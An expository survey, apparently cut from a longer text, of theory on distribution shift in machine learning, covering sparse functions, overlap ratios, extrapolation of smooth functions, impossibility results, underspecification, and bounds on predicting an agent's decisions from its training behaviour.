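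Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the starting vocabulary. He was answering the objection that "grue" is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, then people who learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words need a date to define "green", which for them means "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter".

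Aaronson and colleagues measure complexity by the number of features a function depends on. In their example, a rule must predict whether a stone is green or blue from the time and the kind of stone, emerald or sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the kind of stone, while the grue rule also depends on the time. A function is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k features. A learning method restricted to 1-sparse functions can return the green rule but not the grue one.

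### When the error carries over

Let A be the set of features that the model h or the labelling rule f depends on. The main theorem is that if the features in A have the same joint distribution under the training and shifted distributions, the model's error is the same under both, however the other features change.

If two inputs have the same values on A, the model gives both the same output, and so does the labelling rule, so the model is either right on both or wrong on both. Whether the model is wrong on an input therefore depends only on the input's values on A. The probability of a mistake then depends only on how likely each combination of those values is, and by assumption these probabilities are the same in training and after the shift. Hence e′(h) = e(h). An ordinary generalization guarantee, applied to all k-sparse functions at once, then bounds e(h).

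The total variation distance between the full distributions can be 1 without affecting this result. However, the distributions must agree on combinations of values in A, because these can change while each feature's own frequencies stay the same. In the two-feature example, a model that outputs feature 1 has A = {feature 1}, and its error stays at zero when feature 2 is redrawn. For the model "feature 1 or feature 2", A contains both features. Their combinations change, so the theorem does not apply, and the error rises from 5% to 25%.

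A model can fail on shifted inputs even when the features used by the labelling rule keep their training distribution. Suppose the correct label is always the value of feature 1, and feature 2 is "no" in every training case. A model that outputs feature 1 but reverses it whenever feature 2 is "yes" has no training error. If feature 2 is always "yes" after the shift, this model is wrong on every input, even though the distribution of feature 1 hasn't changed. More than one function can fit the training data, so the shifts a model can withstand depend on which one the learning method returns.

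A preference for sparse functions excludes unnecessary features, but it does not determine which of several equally sparse functions to use. If the two features always agree in training, the models "feature 1" and "feature 2" are both 1-sparse and both fit the training data perfectly. The theorem gives no guarantee for "feature 2", because A again contains both features and their combinations change.

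### The price of searching among features

The learning method does not need to know in advance which features matter. Let n be the number of features and m the number of training examples. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse function that fits the sample perfectly has an error of at most ε on every shifted distribution that agrees with training on the relevant A, provided that

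m ≥ C·( (d + k·log n)/ε )·log( 1/(δε) ).

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the functions available once k features have been chosen. The term k·log n accounts for the search for those features, because there are at most nᵏ ways to choose them and sample sizes grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

For a model that fits its training data perfectly, the finite-class bound on error is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. If the model uses k = 2 yes/no features, each pair of features allows 16 functions. With 1,000 features to choose from, there are 499,500 pairs, and 1,889 examples guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With a million features, 3,271 examples are enough, so a thousandfold increase in features less than doubles the number of examples the bound requires.

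### Partial overlap

Exact agreement on A is rare in practice, so Aaronson and colleagues also allow partial overlap. They use the *weight ratio*, which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner introduced in 2012. At level ε, it is the smallest value of

(training probability of an event) / (shifted probability of the event)

over all events with a shifted probability of at least ε. It lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means full agreement.

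Suppose the weight ratio on A is at least r. If the model's shifted error is ε or more, its set of mistakes is one of the events in the definition, so its training error is at least rε. A model with a training error below rε therefore has a shifted error below ε. The only change to the sample-size formula is that rε replaces ε.

In the two-feature example, the weight ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for any ε up to 0.5, which is the reciprocal of the maximum density ratio of 5. The weight ratio can differ from this reciprocal when some shifted inputs never occur in training. If 1% of shifted inputs are new in this way and the density ratio is at most 2 for the rest, as in an earlier example, the maximum density ratio is infinite and its reciprocal is 0. But if an event has a shifted probability of 11%, at least 10 percentage points come from inputs that do occur in training. Its training probability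 is therefore at least 5%, and the weight ratio at that level is at least 0.05/0.11 = 0.45.

Computing the density ratio on A alone can also make it much smaller. In the earlier example of ten independent features, the maximum ratio falls from 1,024 to 4 if the model and the labelling rule use only two of them.

### Imperfect fit

When no function in the class fits perfectly, the bound needs two further quantities. Let opt be the smallest training error in the class, and let f* be the function that achieves the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training and shifted error. A now contains the features of h and f*, and r is the weight ratio on A. With a large enough sample,

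e′(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

for the function h with the smallest sample error.

The proof compares h with f*, as in the proof of Ben-David and colleagues' theorem. With enough data, e(h) is at most opt + rε, so by the triangle inequality the disagreement between h and f* in training is at most opt + rε + e(f*). Under the shifted distribution, their disagreement is either below ε or at most 1/r times as large as in training, so in both cases it is at most (opt + e(f*))/r + ε. Adding e′(f*) gives an upper bound on e′(h). Since r is at most 1, e′(f*) is at most e′(f*)/r, and since e(f*) + e′(f*) = λ, e′(h) is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε.

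The required sample is also larger, because it now grows with 1/(r²ε²) instead of roughly 1/(rε).

This bound can be uninformative even when overlap is perfect. If the class in the two-feature example contains only functions of feature 2, r is 1, but opt is 0.10 and λ is 0.60, so the bound is 70%.

### From single features to directions

A function that depends on one feature can depend on all of them after a change of coordinates. For example, replacing two measurements with their sum and difference turns a rule about the first measurement into a rule about both new ones. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their results to *subspace juntas*, functions that depend only on k weighted sums of the features. The distributions must match along the directions that h or f uses, but may differ in any way along the perpendicular directions.

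The search is harder when the model can choose among infinitely many directions, because even a very simple rule can then produce a class with infinite VC dimension. One such rule rounds a number down and outputs "yes" if the result is odd. When this rule is applied to every possible weighted sum of the features, the resulting class has infinite VC dimension, so the sample-size formula no longer gives a finite number.

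The dimension is finite if the rule combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which covers networks built from the common ReLU unit. With t inequalities of degree at most ℓ, it is at most

2·( kn + t·C(k+ℓ, ℓ) )·log₂( 12t(ℓ + 1) ),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) counts the ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. This grows in proportion to n, and Aaronson and colleagues show that no bound for such classes can avoid that. With 1,000 features, searching all directions can cost on the order of 1,000 examples where searching single features costs about log 1,000, which is 7.

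### An income predictor moved from California to Texas

To illustrate the theory, Aaronson and colleagues trained a model on 2024 census survey data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on data from Texas. They kept only people in California's 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. After they gave each category its own yes/no column, the data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the features the benchmark normally uses to predict income.

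The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. The table gives averages over five random splits of the California data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

| Columns in use | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
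| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California stays almost flat as the model goes beyond 102 columns, so someone choosing the penalty from California data alone would have little reason to stop there. Accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points over the same range. The decline starts roughly when the model begins to use columns whose frequencies differ noticeably between the two states.

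Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the states one column at a time, whereas the theorem requires agreement on combinations of columns, and they don't know which features determine income. The penalty that limits the number of columns also limits the size of the weights. Between 604 and 702 columns, the penalty weakens a thousandfold and Texan accuracy drops by eight points, while adding the previous 500 columns lowered it by less than two. The steep fall may therefore be due more to large weights than to the number of columns.

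### Which features count as basic, and whether networks are sparse

Whether a rule is sparse depends on the list of features, so sparsity does not refute Goodman. If the list contained the time and "grue or bleen", a 1-sparse rule could predict grueness, and the ordinary rule for green would need both features. Subspace juntas remove this dependence only when the new features are weighted sums of the old ones, and switching two colours at a certain date is not a weighted sum. Aaronson and colleagues accept that sparsity depends on the features, and start from the premise that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing.

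Similarly, the intended rule for the photographs is 1-sparse only if "cat or dog" is itself a feature. Recognizing a cat may require thousands of pixels, and the rule that reverses on yellow needs only one more, so counting pixels hardly favours the intended rule. For sparsity to favour it, something must first turn the pixels into a few meaningful features, and the theorem does not cover how that happens.

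It is also unclear whether trained networks are sparse. Under the theorem's strict definition, a network uses a pixel if changing that pixel could ever change the output, and most networks connect every pixel to the first layer. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this layer often mixes all the coordinates, which is one reason they extend their result to subspaces. They don't measure sparsity in neural networks, and the census experiment used a model with a penalty that enforced sparsity. They list how to recover the right subspace efficiently as an open problem.

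Feature influence cannot distinguish the two rules. The pixel is always red in training, so redrawing it from its own frequencies gives red again, and its influence is zero for both. A developer has to choose new values for it instead. Suppose the developer recolours the pixel in the training photographs and the model's output changes for 2% of them. If the pixel does not affect the right answer, the model can be wrong about a recoloured photograph only if it was wrong about the original or its output changed. Its error on the recoloured photographs is therefore at most e(h) + 2%. This test needs no new labels and works even if the network is only approximately sparse, but the developer must know which feature will change and what values it will take.

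### Simple and complex parts of a model

If a model needs a feature whose distribution changes, the damage can depend on how hard that feature's contribution was to learn. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) studies models that add a contribution from a simple feature s to one from a complex feature c, such as a program that predicts a house's price from its floor area (s) and a photograph (c).

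Let the correct prediction be a(s) + b(c) and the model's prediction â(s) + b̂(c). The *risk* is the average squared difference between the two. The errors in the two parts are u(s) = â(s) − a(s) and v(c) = b̂(c) − b(c), so the total error is u(s) + v(c).

Training does not fix u and v separately. If floor area is partly predictable from the photograph, an error in one part can cancel an error in the other. Let β(c) be the average of u(s) over training cases with the same c, which is the portion of the simple part's error that the complex part can cancel. The total error is then

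( u(s) − β(c) ) + ( v(c) + β(c) ).

For any fixed c, the first bracket averages to zero in training and the second is constant, so their product averages to zero. The training risk therefore equals Q_s + Q_c, where Q_s is the average square of the first bracket and Q_c is the average square of the second.

After the shift, the product may no longer average to zero. But the square of a sum of two numbers is never more than twice the sum of their squares, so the shifted risk is at most twice the sum of the two brackets' average squares under the shifted distribution. The first bracket depends on s and c together, so its average square can grow at most by the maximum density ratio of the pair, R_joint. The second depends only on c, so its average square can grow at most by the ratio for c alone, R_c. Hence

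shifted risk ≤ 2·( R_joint·Q_s + R_c·Q_c ).

Suppose some combinations of area and appearance become 100 times likelier, while no set of photographs becomes more than twice as likely. Let the total training risk be 0.01 and the simple part's risk Q_s be 0.0001. The standard bound multiplies the total risk by the joint ratio, which gives 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. The split gives, with the total risk as an upper limit on Q_c,

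2 × (100 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.06.

The gain depends on Q_s being small. If the simple part accounted for half of the total training risk, the new bound would be slightly worse than the standard one because of the factor of 2.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary training can make Q_s small. They measure a class's complexity by the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a distance t. Suppose the logarithm of this number grows like 1/t² for the complex part. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total risk then falls like 1/√m with m training examples. The complex part contributes only the square of a similar rate, or 1/m, to Q_s. If the simple part has only a few parameters, its contribution also falls like 1/m. With 10,000 training examples, 1/√m is 0.01 and 1/m is 0.0001, which are the figures in the example.

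### Assumptions and tests of the additive theory

The result requires covariate shift, so the average label for each input stays the same. The correct prediction must be the sum of the two parts, each from its own class of bounded functions. Simchowitz and colleagues also assume *conditional completeness*, meaning the complex class can represent the correction β(c) needed to cancel the simple part's predictable error. This holds, for example, if the two features are independent in training and the complex class allows any constant to be added to its functions. It also holds if both parts are linear and the features are jointly Gaussian.

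The joint ratio must normally be finite too. If s and c always agree in training, the complex part can cancel any error in the simple part, so Q_s is zero however wrong the simple part is. But if s and c ever disagree after the shift, the joint ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous. If the simple part is linear, the bound can instead use a comparison of how much s varies around its predicted value before and after the shift, which can remain finite even when s takes only a few values in training and a continuous range later.

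For their experiments with neural networks, Simchowitz and colleagues use a practical definition of simplicity. One feature is simpler than another if a network trained to predict it, or to perform a comparable task with it, generalizes better when there is no distribution shift.

Their cleanest test used two independent synthetic features. Each came from a mixture of two groups, with 1% of training cases in the first group. At test time, they raised this share to as much as 99% for one feature at a time. That shift has a maximum density ratio of 99 in either feature, so the standard bound is the same for both. But the networks' error rose less when the simple feature shifted than when the other did. This was also true of a network that received both features together and did not have to add separate contributions from each.

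They found the same pattern in several other settings:

- **Birds on land or water.** Networks recognized the background in 96% of test images and the type of bird in 88%, which makes the background simpler. A bird classifier's accuracy changed less when the share of land backgrounds changed than when the share of waterbirds did.
- **Satellite images.** Test accuracy was 5 points below training accuracy for the region of the world and 12 points below for the type of land use. A land-use classifier coped better with a change in the share of images from Africa than with a change in the share of zoos.
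- **Celebrity photographs.** Networks learned combinations such as "bald or big lips". They coped better with a change in the frequency of the easier attribute, baldness.
- **A simulated robot arm.** An arm that had learned to push objects from 1,000 expert demonstrations succeeded more often when the object's mass became more variable than when the damping of its own joints did. Mass was the simpler feature.

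The bird and satellite tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the complex feature is also the label. If a classifier is better at recognizing landbirds than waterbirds, changing their proportions changes its accuracy whether or not the feature is complex. The celebrity and robot experiments avoid this problem, but it is still hard to tell whether the shifts in the two features were equally large, for example when comparing a wider range of masses with a wider range of damping.

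Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain why even methods designed for distribution shift have such difficulty beating ordinary training on benchmarks. In practice, developers have more reason to worry about changes in features that are hard for the model to learn than in easy ones. The evidence concerns features that vary at least somewhat independently in training, so it gives no reason to expect a model to be safe when a simple feature has always accompanied the right answer.

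### Extrapolation of smooth functions

Bounds based on sparsity allow any change in unused features, and the additive theory allows large but finite density ratios in used ones. Neither covers a used feature that takes values outside its training range. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows that error can still shrink in that case if the function is smooth enough.

They assume that the function is *holomorphic*, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and equals a power series near every point. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each coordinate. After the shift, coordinate i may take any value between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ, where ωᵢ is at least 1. All shifted inputs may lie outside the training range, so total variation can be 1 and the maximum density ratio infinite. The Wasserstein bound is finite, but its extra term depends only on the distance,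 so it does not shrink as the training error falls.

Their bound multiplies the training error instead of adding a fixed distance. For a class of models, let κ be the largest possible value of

(largest difference between two models on shifted inputs) / (root-mean-square difference between them on training inputs).

Suppose the class contains a model g that approximates the true function f well on both training and shifted inputs. The trained model's error on shifted inputs is at most g's error there plus the difference between the two models. This difference is at most κ times their difference on training inputs. Their difference on training inputs is at most the sum of their errors there. So if κ is moderate, a small training error guarantees a small error on shifted inputs.

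The function f(x) = 1/(x + 3), which is smooth except at −3, where it becomes infinite, illustrates the main obstacle. The best polynomials of increasing degree approximate f on the training range with an error that falls by a factor of about ζ(3) = 5.8 per degree, where ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1). For inputs up to ω = 2, the error of these polynomials falls more slowly, by a factor of about ζ(3)/ζ(2) = 1.6 per degree, so extrapolation still works, but it fails for inputs up to 3 or beyond.

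However, κ can be as large as q·ζ(ω)^q for polynomials of degree q. With degree 10 and ω = 2, this is about 5 million, so noise of one part in a million in the training labels could ruin the prediction. Keeping κ moderate requires a lower degree than the data would otherwise justify. The error then falls only as a power of the sample size, instead of exponentially in the degree.

With many inputs, the error usually falls only as a power of the sample size even without a shift, so stable extrapolation may cost little extra. Adcock and colleagues give each coordinate a number bᵢ, which is larger if the function is less smooth in that coordinate, and give the function a total smoothness budget η. Extrapolation is possible if, for some p between 0 and 1,

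Σ bᵢ·( ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) − 1 ) < η,

and if the products bᵢ·ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1) also shrink fast enough along the list of coordinates. Without noise, the error after m examples is then at most a constant times

(m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p).

A smaller p gives a faster rate but makes the condition stricter, so for inputs further outside the training range, either the function must be smoother or the rate is slower. One test function is, up to a scaling constant, the product of 32 factors of the form 1/(xᵢ + 1 + 2i²), so later coordinates matter less. If every coordinate may reach 1.1, the theory predicts an error that falls roughly like m^(−0.41). At 1.2, the exponent is only −0.15, and from 1.343 onwards the theory no longer predicts convergence.

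The permitted range can grow without limit along the list of coordinates if the later ones matter little enough. Suppose bᵢ shrinks like 1/i³ and ωᵢ = i^(1/4), so the 10,000th coordinate may reach ten times its training limit. With a large enough smoothness budget, the error falls almost like m^(−1.17), compared with almost m^(−2) when the inputs stay in the training range. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality.

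In their experiments, polynomials fitted to the 32-factor function still converged when every coordinate could reach 1.8, well past the theoretical limit. They also trained ordinary neural networks on a standard formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs. The error fell roughly as m^(−0.40) within the training range and as m^(−0.19) when inputs could reach 1.3. At these rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in the first case and 38 times as much in the second.

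The proofs apply only to specially constructed networks, not to the ones in the experiments. The constructed networks' hidden weights can take only certain values, and their design uses the limits ωᵢ, while the networks in the experiments used no information about the shifted range. The constructed networks also perform no better than polynomials, and finding the best polynomial by the method in the proof would generally take too much computation. Adcock and colleagues do not explain why ordinarily trained networks extrapolate as well as they do.

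Holomorphy is a strong assumption that suits many physical formulas and differential equations. It excludes yes/no labelling rules, which jump from one answer to the other, and a colour that switches abruptly in 2030. For numerical predictions, smoothness can therefore rule out some grue-like functions that sparsity was meant to exclude.

Smoothness cannot distinguish between features that always occur together in training. In Adcock and colleagues' setting, every training coordinate varies independently, so the effect of each one can be learned from the data. If coordinates x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training, the functions f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ would be equally smooth and fit the data equally well.

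## What training behaviour leaves undetermined

If two features always occur together in training, a preference for sparse or smooth functions does not show which of them determines the label. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, under some common assumptions, no learning method can reliably find out, even if it also has unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution.

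### Which assumptions guarantee transfer

Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled shifted inputs. They examine three assumptions:

- The shift is a covariate shift, so each input keeps its correct label.
- The divergence d is small, so no event on which two functions in the class disagree changes much in probability.
- The joint error λ is small, so some function in the class is accurate on both distributions.

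A model h with low error e(h) on the training distribution also has low error e′(h) on the shifted distribution if the divergence d between the distributions and the joint error λ are both small, because e′(h) ≤ e(h) + ½d + λ. Ben-David and colleagues prove that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition.

Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough, as the example of the lender shows. Its training applicants are all an even number of days old, and its later applicants are all an odd number of days old. As before, the class contains one function for each age limit, and half the divergence is 0.0001. But suppose the correct decision for every training applicant is "no". This fits a labelling rule that gives "no" for everyone, but also one that gives "no" for even ages and "yes" for odd ones.

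Both rules satisfy covariate shift, since each gives every age a fixed label. Under each rule, the class also contains a function that labels every later applicant correctly, by rejecting them all under the first rule and approving them all under the second. But under the second rule, no single age limit is accurate on both groups, and the joint error is at least 0.9999.

The learner receives the same data whichever rule is correct. Whatever model it returns, each odd-aged applicant gets the wrong decision under exactly one of the rules. The model's shifted errors under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Because the samples are random, the theorem bounds a probability. For any learner and any sample sizes, one of the rules gives a shifted error of at least 50% with probability at least 1/2.

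Making the two groups look alike would not help, because it would remove information about which distribution an input came from. Zhao warns that this information may also be relevant to the input's label, and under the second rule the label depends only on it.

The other proof combines covariate shift with a small joint error. Suppose training ages are spread uniformly over the whole age range, while the later applicants all come from the youngest 1% of that range. In training, the correct decision is "no" for applicants in the next 2% of the range and "yes" for everyone else. Within the youngest 1%, training ages are again even numbers and later ages are odd numbers, so the correct decisions for the later applicants could be all "yes" or all "no".

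If the correct decision for the shifted applicants is "yes", approving everyone gives a training error of 2% and no shifted error. If it is "no", approving only applicants above the youngest 3% gives a training error of 1% and no shifted error. The joint error is at most 2% in both cases, but the training data do not determine which function to use. The danger appears in the bound's divergence term, which is half the divergence and equals 0.99 here.

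### Reweighting and overlap

A common remedy for shift is to reweight the training examples so that their inputs resemble the shifted ones. This can succeed or fail, as a variant of the last example shows, in which the later applicants have the same ages as the youngest 1% in training. Ordinary training approves only applicants above the youngest 3%, because that age limit has the lowest training error, 1%. Reweighting puts all the weight on the youngest 1%, whom the training labels approve, so the resulting model approves everyone.

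Reweighting lowers the shifted error from 100% to 0% if the labels stay the same, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the lender has since decided to reject the youngest applicants. The labelled training data and the unlabelled later applications are identical in both cases.

Covariate shift holds only in the first case, so the assumption matters when training covers the shifted inputs. If the density ratio is at most R, covariate shift gives the bound e′(h) ≤ R·e(h). Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption in a sense irrelevant to guarantees based on d and λ, but this bound uses neither quantity.

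The impossibility proofs rely on shifted inputs that never occur in training, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the result would still hold if each of these inputs had a very small training probability. That probability must be small enough that the training sample is unlikely to contain such inputs, so the argument does not cover distributions that overlap substantially.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a later paper by Ben-David and Urner, proves that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when the class contains a perfect function for the shifted distribution. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, it holds even if the divergence is zero and every event is at least half as likely in training as after the shift.

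Suppose there are a million possible inputs, of which a random half are labelled "yes" and the rest "no". Training inputs come from the whole million, but shifted inputs come from only the "yes" half or only the "no" half. The class contains two functions, "always yes" and "always no", one of which is correct on every shifted input. To find out which, the learner needs an unlabelled shifted input that also appears among its labelled training examples. With 100 training inputs and 100 shifted inputs, the chance of a match is at most 1%. With 1,000 of each, the expected number of matches is one.

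The density ratio in this case never exceeds 2, but both functions err on half of the training inputs, so the ratio bound is 100%. Overlap gives a useful guarantee only for a model that already does well in training. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings where most of the examples the learner needs can be unlabelled shifted inputs.

### Models with equal accuracy that behave differently

These theorems concern the worst case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same model many times to examine whether ordinary training leaves behaviour undetermined in practice.

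A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If one of these models has a fault, retraining with a different random seed may give a different fault or none. Other faults come from a conflict between accuracy and the intended behaviour. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink improves accuracy on the training distribution, so the most accurate model would use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault.

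The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10, but also one with β = 1.1 and D = 1. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 0.4% in the second. In their experiments, the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

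They found a similar ambiguity in real genetic data. Models that predict a trait from a person's genes usually use one variant chosen from each group of highly correlated genetic variants. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants, using data from mostly British people. The models were about equally accurate on other British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so testing on British people was almost no help in choosing a model for the others. A standard tool's choice of variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data but no better on the non-British data.

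D'Amour and colleagues retrained neural networks after changing a minor detail of training, such as the random seed. They checked that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out accuracy and then gave them *stress tests*. Some stress tests measure accuracy on separate groups or on shifted data. Others measure whether the output changes when one aspect of the input is changed, much as feature influence does.

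"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that were trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and differed only in their random seeds. Their held-out accuracy was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. The paper also tested 30 copies of a larger model, Big Transfer, which all started from one network trained on a separate set of images and differed only in the final stage of training. Their accuracy was 86.2%, give or take 0.09 points. The copies of each model could still perform quite differently on shifted images.

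The researchers also found underspecification in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, although the evidence was subtle in some cases. They regard the test as conservative because changing the random seed yields only a small part of the range of models a pipeline could return. Models trained with different seeds may behave alike and still share a flaw that other equally accurate models lack.

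These results date from 2020 and do not show how much copies of the far larger models trained since then would vary. Repeating the test on a large model requires a full training run for each copy. Repeating only the final stage, as with Big Transfer, takes less compute, but all the copies inherit the same result from the first stage, including anything that stage settled arbitrarily.

### Predicting an agent's decisions

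An observer wants to know which labels a classifier will give, or which decision an agent (a system that chooses decisions for their consequences) will choose in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds for agents, assuming that the agent acts as if it had a *world model*.

The agent's world model is a *structural causal model*, a set of rules that compute each variable from other variables and from hidden causes. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected *utility* in its world model, where utility is a score Y between 0 and 1. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their consequences in training but not its world model.

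The central assumption is *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every possible decision, its world model gives all the variables the same joint probabilities as the environment does. Grounding fixes how often each outcome follows each decision in training but not what causes those outcomes, so agents grounded in the same environment can have different world models.

The *preference gap* G(d, d\*) is the expected utility of decision d minus that of d\*, calculated in the agent's world model for the new environment. If G(d, d\*) is positive in every world model that fits the data, the observer can conclude that the agent will not choose d\*.

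In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Z is a patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it fails. Patients fall into five hidden types, each 20% of the population.

| Type | Blood pressure Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works |
| 3 | 0 | works | fails |
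| 4 | 1 | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded agent chooses treatment 1 in training. Suppose all patients also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure, Z, to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so nothing changes for them. For the other 60%, the training data contain no outcomes with Z = 1.

World models that fit the data can fill this gap in different ways. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. So the observer cannot tell which treatment the agent will choose.

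### When an intervention rules out a decision

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when an intervention sets Z to a known value z. Let P_d(z, Y=1) be the probability in training that Z equals z and the outcome is good when the agent takes decision d. If outcomes are either good or bad and the agent uses no other information about the case, the smallest possible preference gap is

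P_d(z, Y=1) − [ P_d\*(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d\*(z) ].

The observer can rule out d\* if and only if this is positive for some other decision d.

The formula gives the lower limit for the worst possibility, in which d always fails and d\* always works in the cases that the intervention changes. A world model with this property can still fit the training data, because those cases never had Z = z in training. In the medical example, the lower limit is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both limits are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment.

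If the decision does not affect Z, 1 − P(z) is the total variation distance between the training distribution of Z and its new distribution. It enters the limit much as total variation enters the error bounds. Ruling out d\* requires the difference in success rates between the two decisions among training cases with Z = z, multiplied by P(z), to exceed 1 − P(z). A difference in success rates is at most 1, so d\* can be ruled out only if Z equals z in more than half of training cases. In the medical example the difference is 0.5, so Z would have to equal 1 in more than two thirds of training cases.

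The condition is stricter if the agent bases its decisions on further information about each patient. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, the observer can rule out a decision only if Z equals z in more than 90% of training cases.

The difficulty arises partly because patients who naturally have Z = 1 may differ in hidden ways from patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed. If the observer and the agent could assume that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and the outcome, the first group would represent everyone. Treatment 1 works for all of that group and treatment 0 for half, so the gap would be 0.5 and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits also tighten under the weaker assumption that no such hidden cause remains after accounting for a further observed variable.

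### Several environments and unknown shifts

Theorem 2 covers an agent grounded in several environments, in which experiments have already fixed some of the variables that the intervention will change. For each of the two decisions, the observer can use the environment that gives the tightest limit on that decision's expected utility. Bellot and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is never looser than the one from the original environment alone.

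Suppose an intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet. Each already has its new value in 80% of training cases, and the two are independent, so both do in 64%. If treatment 1's success rate in those cases is 0.5 higher than treatment 0's, the lower limit on the difference after the intervention is 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.36 = −0.04. Now suppose the agent is also grounded in a hospital where everyone already gets the new diet, and the 0.5 difference holds there too. The intervention can change only blood pressure in that hospital, so the limit rises to 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.20, and the observer can rule out treatment 0.

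In Theorem 3, the agent learns that something about Z will change, but not how. The lower limit is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the training data. For example, the shift might reverse every patient's blood pressure in the agent's world model. The data don't show what any patient's outcome would have been with the opposite blood pressure, so a world model can fit the data even if treatment 1 fails for everyone and treatment 0 works for everyone after the shift.

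Knowing how common the inputs will be restores some constraint on the agent's behaviour (Theorem 4). In the medical example, the hospital starts treating older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% of patients in training. The observer and the agent both know the 90% figure but not what causes the change.

The training data bound both treatments' success rates for older patients with Z = 1. Treatment 1 worked for 40% of the population with Z = 1 in training, so it would fail at that blood pressure for at most 60% of the population. It must therefore work for at least 30 of the older patients' 90 percentage points, a success rate of at least 0.33. Treatment 0 failed for 20% of the population with Z = 1, so it can work for at most 80 of the 90 points, a rate of at most 0.89. Treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is therefore at least 0.33 − 0.89 = −0.56.

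In the other direction, the theorem gives a limit of −1, which excludes nothing. Bellot and colleagues point out that this bound is not always the best possible. Here the formula allows treatment 1 to have a success rate above 100%, and capping the rate at 100% tightens the limit to −0.89. If all the older patients had Z = 1, the theorem would give the same limits as Theorem 1, −0.4 and −0.8.

### Inexact world models and proxy goals

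Exact grounding is a strong requirement, so Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. For the drug that sets Z to 1, they report limits of −0.55 and −0.88. They found these by sampling probabilities at random, which can miss the worst case. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9, because each relevant probability in the agent's model can be off by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction, except one that is already zero.

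An agent may also have learned to pursue a proxy for the intended utility. Suppose the medical system maximizes its own measure of health, Y\*, which is 1 with probability at least 0.9 when the treatment really works. The limit for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and the limit for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

| What the observer assumes | Limit for treatment 1 over 0 | Limit for treatment 0 over 1 |
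|---|---|---|
| The drug sets Z to 1, exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
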